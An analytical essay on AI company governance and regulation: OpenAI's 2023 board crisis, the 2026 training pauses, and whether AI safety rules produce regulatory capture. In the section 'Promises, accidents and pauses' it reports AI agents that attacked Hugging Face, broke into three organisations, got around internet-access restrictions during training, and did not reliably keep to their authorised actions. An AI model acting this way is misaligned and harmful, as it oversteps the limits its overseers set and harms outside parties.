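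The directors had legal authority but couldn't keep the staff. Good Morning America (2024) recounts that Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the company's mission. She later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by claiming she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately.

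Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and said at trial that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman got his job back on 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

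One unnamed source told The Free Press that almost all the employees who threatened to quit shared e/acc's outlook. That is weak evidence of what 770 people believed, and many of them had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had withheld information and in some cases lied outright, and that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. PYMNTS reported that she also said he hadn't disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

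Jurors in Musk's lawsuit heard similar complaints from other witnesses in May 2026. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Murati said Altman would tell different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)).

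### Was it a takeover by effective altruists?

Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to EA, had two of the board's six votes. Removing Altman required their votes as well as Sutskever's and D'Angelo's, and directors in their place who cared more about OpenAI's commercial success might have refused. It is therefore important to know who started the effort and why.

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Sutskever was a scientist who had co-founded OpenAI and Murati was one of its most senior executives, so this doesn't look like outsiders infiltrating the company.

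Toner wrote after leaving the board that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for a committee of the new board, agreed with her after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision to remove Altman came from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI never released the full report, and Toner and OpenAI both had reasons to play safety down. Toner could avoid looking like a zealot, and OpenAI could reassure its customers.

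Sutskever's memo is better evidence of motive, because he wrote it before the dismissal and was trying to keep it from leaking. The passages that lawyers read to him when he testified under oath are mostly about how Altman treated colleagues. One is about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board, but even there Sutskever's complaint was that Altman had lied to Murati about another executive's opinion. Sutskever admitted that he had taken this from Murati and hadn't checked it, so the memo is much better evidence of why the directors acted than of what Altman did.

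Honesty and safety were hard to separate at OpenAI, however, because directors whose job is to keep AGI beneficial need a chief executive who tells them the truth. McCauley testified that their doubts came when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to a Reuters story carried by 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever said at trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Fear of AGI probably made the directors less willing to tolerate behaviour that another board might have forgiven. But they didn't need EA to feel that way, and Sutskever, who thought dismissal was appropriate, had come to the subject through AI research.

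The best evidence for a takeover is Sutskever's testimony that OpenAI's remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said that he opposed the idea, that Toner was the most supportive director as he remembered it, and that he didn't know which company had approached the other. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied on social media that she hadn't arranged the call and that he was wrong to say the other directors had supported a merger. Sutskever is not a neutral witness, since he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

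If the merger had gone ahead, people with close ties to EA would have run both companies. But the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and we'd expect anyone planning a takeover to have dealt with those beforehand. Toner could also have got the idea of helping a rival from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

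Toner may also have had a personal motive. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. So her seat was at risk in the weeks before she voted to remove Altman.

Effective altruists had less power at OpenAI after the crisis than before it. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who testified for Musk, said the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another that studied how to keep very capable AI under human control. We'd expect this if the departed directors had been protecting that work. But Campbell had already seen the company turn from research towards commercial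 products while she worked there, so the old directors can't have been protecting it very effectively.

### Promises, accidents and pauses

Anthropic's best-known safety promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, was to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. A new version of the policy without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued.

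The old pledge could have cost Anthropic sales without costing its rivals anything, and Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to EA, gave it up. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of EA's largest grant-maker, had been working on the company's safety policies for more than a year when the change came. The decision counts against the idea that believers put caution ahead of commerce, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders are insincere. Someone who fears AI can sincerely think that a cautious company does more good by staying in the lead than by dropping out. But that reasoning can be used to justify almost any commercially attractive decision as a safety measure.

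OpenAI's restructuring was a partial defeat for safety advocates. The company had limited its investors' profits and put a non-profit in charge so that commercial pressure wouldn't override its mission. In December 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but it still removed the limits on profits. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

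David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that the non-profit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the non-profit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion. Neither point shows whether the mission is better protected. The non-profit is richer and still formally in charge, but investors now have more to gain when the company puts growth first.

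The companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026, after serious accidents. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that about 700 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

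OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

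The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The August pauses had little visible effect on sales. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released a new Claude model the day after its post. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's business more, because Anthropic had launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, six days before the news came out. The shelving is the clearest case among these decisions of a company accepting a disadvantage against a rival for safety.

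### Why the companies stopped

The two companies paused some of their work in 2026, within weeks of their own accidents. The heads of both had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and advocates first asked for a pause that spring, so neither long-held beliefs nor years of advocacy can explain the timing.

The scope of the pauses also suggests that the accidents prompted them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped the kinds of work in which agents had escaped or might escape, such as hacking tests and training with tools. Advocates' 2023 open letter had instead called on every company to stop training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and no company did so.

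Meta has only slight ties to EA, and Zuckerberg has never shared the movement's fears. Even so, he said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. A similar delay at OpenAI therefore doesn't show that advocates caused it.

The effect of legal fears is harder to separate from that of the accidents, because accidents also create legal risk. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers may face lawsuits or worse, whatever its executives believe about extinction. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, when the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several AI companies. OpenAI's reversal on its corporate structure is a clearer example of legal pressure, since no accident preceded it. Safety advocates and former employees had campaigned for the non-profit to keep control, but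 the attorneys general had legal powers over the conversion.

Marketing explains the 2023 statement better than it explains what the companies did in 2026. A company that wants attention for its caution would presumably announce that it had shelved a dangerous model, but the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report. To explain the earlier warnings, The New Atlantis suggests that AI executives had watched the backlash against social media companies and had probably learned to build relationships with policymakers early. That would explain why Altman went to the Senate in 2023, but not why OpenAI would withhold a product.

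Employees may have influenced executives more than any outside group did. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, and Altman repeated the phrase when he agreed, so both executives at least adopted the employees' language. We can't tell from the dates whether the letter or the attack affected them more. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had shown that they could overrule the board by threatening to leave, but they did so to bring back Altman, whom safety-minded directors had removed.

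Advocates can also influence executives through pressure from staff. In "Gods and Demons", a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao writes that online forums for EA and AI safety encouraged readers to steer the major companies, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, by taking jobs there. Many did, and by her account they replenished OpenAI's safety staff after Anthropic's founders left. This claim of influence has better support than the story about the board. Accelerationists would still need to show that these employees changed particular decisions, and that they got their views from the movement rather than from working on the technology.

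Internal records could settle much of this. Outsiders know a fair amount about the 2023 dismissal only because Musk's lawsuit put Sutskever's memo and the directors' recollections before a court. Similar records from August and September 2026 would show whether the people who ordered the pauses were discussing the attack, their lawyers' advice, the employees' letter or a call from someone like Dustin Moskovitz.

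## What is regulatory capture, and how could safety rules lead to it?

Industries sometimes capture regulation by obtaining rules that protect them from competitors. Campaigners who want the same rules for moral reasons can help them without meaning to. AI safety rules could have this effect if compliance takes a far larger share of a start-up's revenue than of an incumbent's. Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak, and the AI policy experts whom researchers interviewed in early 2024 worried more about this.

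### George Stigler's theory

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mostly for the industry's benefit. This challenged the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though people now associate the idea with him more than with anyone else.

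Stigler started from the fact that only the state can lawfully force people to do things. An industry can ask the state for a subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products or fixed prices. A subsidy attracts new companies, which then claim a share of it. Limits on entry keep the gains with existing companies, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek them. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

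Stigler also had to explain why voters put up with this. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and he thought an informed public would have rejected them in a direct vote. But people can't vote on every rule, so they elect representatives and give them wide discretion. The quotas cost each American roughly $25 a year, which is too little to make most people study oil policy, while the refiners had a strong reason to lobby.

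Stigler tested the theory on state limits on truck size and weight. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. This pattern is consistent with his theory, but also with legislatures having mixed motives. Heavy trucks damage weak roads, as Stigler acknowledged, so a legislature that cared only about the public would also have considered road quality. For the larger, six-wheel trucks, the three factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation between states.

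A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after the article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Its main example is the claim that regulation is acquired "as a rule."

Stigler also thought small companies had more influence in politics than their market share would give them, and his figures on the oil import quotas support this. The smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. His theory therefore doesn't predict that regulation will always favour the largest companies. Accelerationists who expect AI rules to do so need to show that legislators would not favour small AI developers as they favoured small refiners.

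### What counts as proof

Later researchers widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review distinguishes a narrow meaning of capture, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that supervise them, from a broad one, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. Neither kind requires bribery. Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella also considered threats, since an official who wants to serve the public may hold back because a company could retaliate.

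As the idea of capture broadened, capture became easier to allege. Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose it far too readily, and they partly blame Stigler, who recommended inferring a rule's real purpose from who gained by it. But almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some, whatever the legislators intended.

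Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard. They say that anyone who alleges capture should describe the public interest specifically enough that others could show the description to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Because a motive alone doesn't prove capture, the accuser should also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

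This standard requires intent from the industry but not from its allies. If advocates obtained a rule by themselves and it happened to benefit Anthropic, that would not be capture by Anthropic, however much it hurt competitors. Carpenter and Moss say that groups outside the industry can also capture rules, such as activists who value safety more than the public does. Guillaume Verdon's complaint that effective altruists use altruism as a cover for acquiring power describes something closer to that kind of capture. To prove it, he would have to show that the public wants less protection from AI than the activists ask for.

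Officials can also come to think like the companies they regulate, and they may not notice it happening. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture, a term they take from the legal scholar James Kwak. It is harder to prove than a donation or a job offer, but they apply the same standard, so a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if companies deliberately brought it about for private gain and it harmed the public.

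The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the best American example, doesn't clearly meet it. They accept that their standard may miss some real cases. If an allegation against a company doesn't meet the standard, that doesn't clear the company, but it is a good reason not to treat the allegation as a finding.

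### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and people with a commercial interest can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws for religious reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when legal shops closed.

The two groups don't have to meet or approve of each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to pass the law, while the bootleggers, who can't make their own case in public, can reward politicians who vote for it. This makes the law easier for a politician to support than if only one group wanted it. Neither group has to lie, because the Baptists believe what they say and the bootleggers can keep quiet.

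Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) applied this model to AI. His Baptists are people who believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he wrote that "they really mean it". His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

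Andreessen then weakens the distinction by suggesting that anyone who receives a salary or grant to promote fear of AI is probably a bootlegger too. The critic Alan Jacobs objected that one of the supposed examples, a Stanford report, came from researchers who already worked there and who found many benefits in AI as well as dangers. He added that Andreessen earns more the more AI succeeds. If being paid for a view makes someone a bootlegger, the label also applies to Andreessen and almost everyone else with a professional opinion about AI.

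Andreessen's main historical evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. According to the Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman makes the more limited claim that Dodd-Frank made banking rules expensive to follow and that many smaller banks left the market as a result. Their exit hurt competition, but it doesn't show that the big banks asked for the rules, or that the public would have been better off without them.

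The analogy with alcohol is also imperfect. The law removed bootleggers' legal competitors, and bootleggers had no compliance costs because they ignored it. An AI company that sells openly has to obey the rule it supports, so it gains an advantage only if the rule hurts its competitors more.

### How a fixed cost can favour large companies

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer the same $2 million a year for testing, record-keeping and staff to deal with the regulator. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 40% for a start-up with $5 million, which might put the start-up out of business.

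Now suppose legislators apply the rule only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Burden if the rule covers every company | Burden if it covers only companies above $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 40% | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The threshold removes almost all the harm to small companies. The rules still cost a company just above it 20 times as large a share of revenue as they cost the largest company, but that share is only 0.4%, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. Real proposals could be closer to the middle column or the right-hand one, depending on their thresholds and costs.

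The example leaves out what happens as a company grows. A start-up's investors care about what it could become, so a rule that applies only to large companies can still make the start-up less attractive to them. They would hardly notice if reaching the size at which the rule applies added only $2 million a year in costs. They would care much more if the company also had to apply for a licence that the government might refuse.

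An exempt start-up may also depend on a company that isn't exempt. Many small companies build products on open-weight models that larger developers publish. If the rule led one of those developers to keep its next model private, start-ups that rely on its models couldn't use the new one, even though they are exempt themselves.

Delay can cost more than compliance. If developers had to wait six months for approval before releasing a model, a start-up that spends $1 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $6 million, equal to three years of compliance costs. An incumbent could keep selling its previous model during the wait.

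Legislators also have to choose what the threshold measures. A threshold based on training computation could cover a start-up with a very large model and only $5 million in sales. The $2 million burden would again be 40% of its revenue, but only 0.2% of its funding if it had raised $1 billion to train the model, so revenue may be a misleading comparison for such a company.

### Capture that keeps rules weak

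Companies can also gain by preventing regulation. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies get a rule weakened or persuade the regulator not to enforce it, and the public loses protection it should have had. They say most of the capture that has worried people in recent decades was corrosive. One of their examples involves pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks.

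They expect companies to cooperate more easily to oppose rules than to support them. A barrier to entry helps some companies and hurts others, but removing a costly rule saves almost every company money. An AI start-up and an incumbent, for example, might disagree about licences but both oppose a law that made them pay for the harm their models cause.

A weak rule can also protect an industry by reassuring the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision" while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that scholars have quoted his letter for decades as proof of capture, although it shows only what one person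 with a stake in the matter expected.

Opponents of regulation can also have Baptists and bootleggers. A programmer may sincerely believe that everyone should be free to study and modify AI models, and an investor may want to avoid the cost of regulation. The investor can then oppose a rule by using the programmer's argument, which is more persuasive in public than an appeal to profits. Yandle's model is therefore not a reason to suspect only the people who want rules.

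This makes exemptions hard to judge. In the worked example, the exemption protects small companies from a cost they can't afford. But a company that could do serious harm might also lobby for an exemption, or for a higher threshold, to avoid being tested. To tell these cases apart, we have to know whether the exempt companies pose the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

### What AI policy experts said

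The best available evidence on how specialists see the problem comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, which draws on 17 anonymous interviews from January and February 2024. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Most interviewees were researchers or worked for think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. Thirteen interviews were with experts in the United States and the rest were with Europeans. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses.

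They asked what companies wanted from AI policy, then showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence it and asked which mattered most. Experts named these six most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
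| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige to win officials over | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship, events and relationships | 7 |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time. One expert who discussed status said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that the people who build AI are not afraid of it. Another thought some politicians adopt executives' views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

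Agenda-setting can involve real safety work. Interviewees mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023. Some worried that companies were setting the terms for later regulation by publishing their own standards first. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can be useful.

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak AI rules or none at all. One described industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computation threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Two others independently brought up the French start-up Mistral, a new entrant rather than an incumbent. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements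 of the Act.

Only three interviewees talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers weren't yet trying to build barriers through regulation because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That was a reasonable point in early 2024, but the companies' growth has since made it outdated. The other said that worries about regulatory barriers don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", presumably because a company that can pay for one can also pay for compliance. This argument still holds for frontier companies, but it barely applies to small developers who adapt open-weight models.

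Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen among those whose accusations seem to serve their own interests.

Their study shows what informed people were worried about, not how often capture happens. The researchers chose interviewees partly through personal referrals, and their counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how well it worked. Accelerationists might also distrust the study because Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose head had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, and because the sample left out AI companies' staff. If these experts mostly wanted stronger rules, they would probably worry about weak ones, so their fears are poor evidence that entry barriers are not a problem.

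In a 2025 article, "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture", the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to companies that would use it for their own benefit and to the public's detriment, and that writers on AI ethics have given this too little attention. His warning is a reason to design rules carefully, but vulnerability to capture doesn't show that capture has happened. A government that leaves AI unregulated is also vulnerable to corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or blocked.

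### When a company supports a rule

A company may support a safety rule because it agrees with the aim, or because it expects some rule to pass anyway and prefers one that its engineers can follow. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested a more self-interested reason: a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then spends little extra, while its competitors have to catch up.

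The limits on cotton dust in American textile mills show why such cases are hard to interpret. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply. He thought they now valued the rule as an obstacle to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules can last for other reasons, including public support and the difficulty of changing any American law. Even if Viscusi was right about the companies, their later support is weak evidence of why the government introduced the rule, because they had wanted it changed before they complied.

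The same problem arises if an AI company supports mandatory testing after it has built a testing team. Draft rules written by the company, or private requests for terms that would hurt smaller competitors, would be much better evidence of capture than its public support. A request to exempt small companies would be evidence against capture, unless the company made it only because it knew legislators would insist on the exemption anyway.

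Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests reduce a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than it would be with no rule. Capture is strong when the damage is so great that the public would do better if the government abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $30 million, a net gain of $70 million. If lobbying adds $40 million a year in costs to consumers by keeping competitors out, the public still gains $30 million, so the capture is weak. If lobbying adds $80 million instead, the public loses $10 million a year and the capture is strong.

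Drug regulation involves a similar trade-off. Peltzman notes that large, established companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. The tests both protect patients and reduce competition, so a regulator has to ask whether cheaper tests would protect patients equally well. In his essay, Andreessen opposes any regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Evidence that a safety rule favoured incumbents would support changing the rule, but it would support his position only if the rule did more harm than good and nobody could fix it.

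## Would the proposed safety rules favour the largest AI companies?

American safety laws put most of their duties on AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do little to keep newcomers out. Licensing, or compulsory testing before release, could hurt competition much more, especially if approval took months. The European Union's rules fall in between, because a start-up with almost no sales can have the same duties as Google. Developers of open-weight models have a separate problem, since they can't monitor or withdraw the copies they give away.

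### Who has to do what

Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. He said that computing power would be the easiest way to set the threshold and capability a better one, but he named no figure, so nobody can say whom the licence would have kept out. He added that the rules shouldn't slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

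In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. These duties did not depend on revenue, so a start-up that raised enough money to train such a model would have had the same duties as an established company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that it covered only large and expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that such rules favour the largest companies.

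California then enacted SB 53 in 2025, which relies on disclosure. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold still has to publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law as amended. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two as transparency legislation.

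The European Union's AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Nearly all of them must document their models, describe the training data and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless the developer persuades the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk.

| Rule | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
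| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's licence (proposed 2023) | Developers above an unspecified level of capability | Meet safety standards and pass audits | Loss of the licence |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, reasonable care | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation |
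| California's SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended) | As in California | Similar disclosures, register with the state, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect against theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

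Congress is considering a bill with more tiers, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, describes the tiers. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire an organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. This duty would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The commentary is wary of the bill but concedes that a new company in a garage wouldn't have to deal with a licensing board.

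Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion, spent $150 million of it on computing to train a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, and sold $5 million in subscriptions. SB 1047 would have covered it in full, and the EU's upper tier presumably does. SB 53 requires only the short report and incident reports from it, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt it from the licensed assessor requirement. Well-funded companies with few sales are the most plausible future rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a revenue test protects competition more than a high computing threshold does.

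The choice of computing threshold matters. According to Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Anthropic, a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more. If those figures are right, the draft would label many models "frontier" that are far behind the leading ones. But the definition of a frontier model doesn't by itself determine which developers have duties. California, for example, also applies a revenue test.

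Dario Amodei replied to the general charge in a post of August 2026, which Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The exemptions in SB 53 and RAISE support his claim about smaller competitors. It is harder to say that these laws slow down frontier companies, because publishing a safety framework doesn't delay a model by much.

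### What compliance costs

Most official cost estimates are for related rules rather than the proposed safety rules themselves. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, never finalised, that would have required developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report regularly on their training plans and safety tests. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies, or $1 million at an assumed $200 an hour. If a single company paid the whole amount, it would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold. It would be about 0.0015% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to the Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

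The European estimates are higher relative to small companies' revenue. Consultants working for the European Commission estimated in 2021 that setting up a quality management system would cost a company without one between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. Their estimates covered the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, not the rules for general-purpose models. For a company with €10 million in revenue, which the American frontier laws would not cover, the highest of these figures is 3.3% of a year's sales. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that one high-risk product could cut such a company's profits by 40%. The consultants objected that many companies already have quality systems and would not pay the full amount.

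Outside evaluation looks much more expensive than paperwork. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which argues that Anthropic's proposals would create a cartel, says the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate. The same amount would be 4% of revenue for a company at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold, and 40% for one at California's $500 million threshold. A smaller company with fewer models would presumably need less evaluation, but a revenue threshold suitable for disclosure still seems too low for continuous evaluation. The FRONTIER Act does set a higher threshold for its licensed assessors.

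Penalties can favour large companies too. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties, but trivial for Anthropic. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit burdens large and medium-sized companies about equally, but the €15 million limit falls harder on small ones. A start-up with €5 million in annual sales could in theory be fined three years of revenue, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

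### The data protection precedent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the nearest precedent with measured effects on competition. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers of their advertising, analytics and other tools. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

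In a second study, Rebecca Janßen and three other economists followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found a more lasting loss. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Losing an app doesn't necessarily mean losing a company, and many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because some of the apps that were never released might have become popular.

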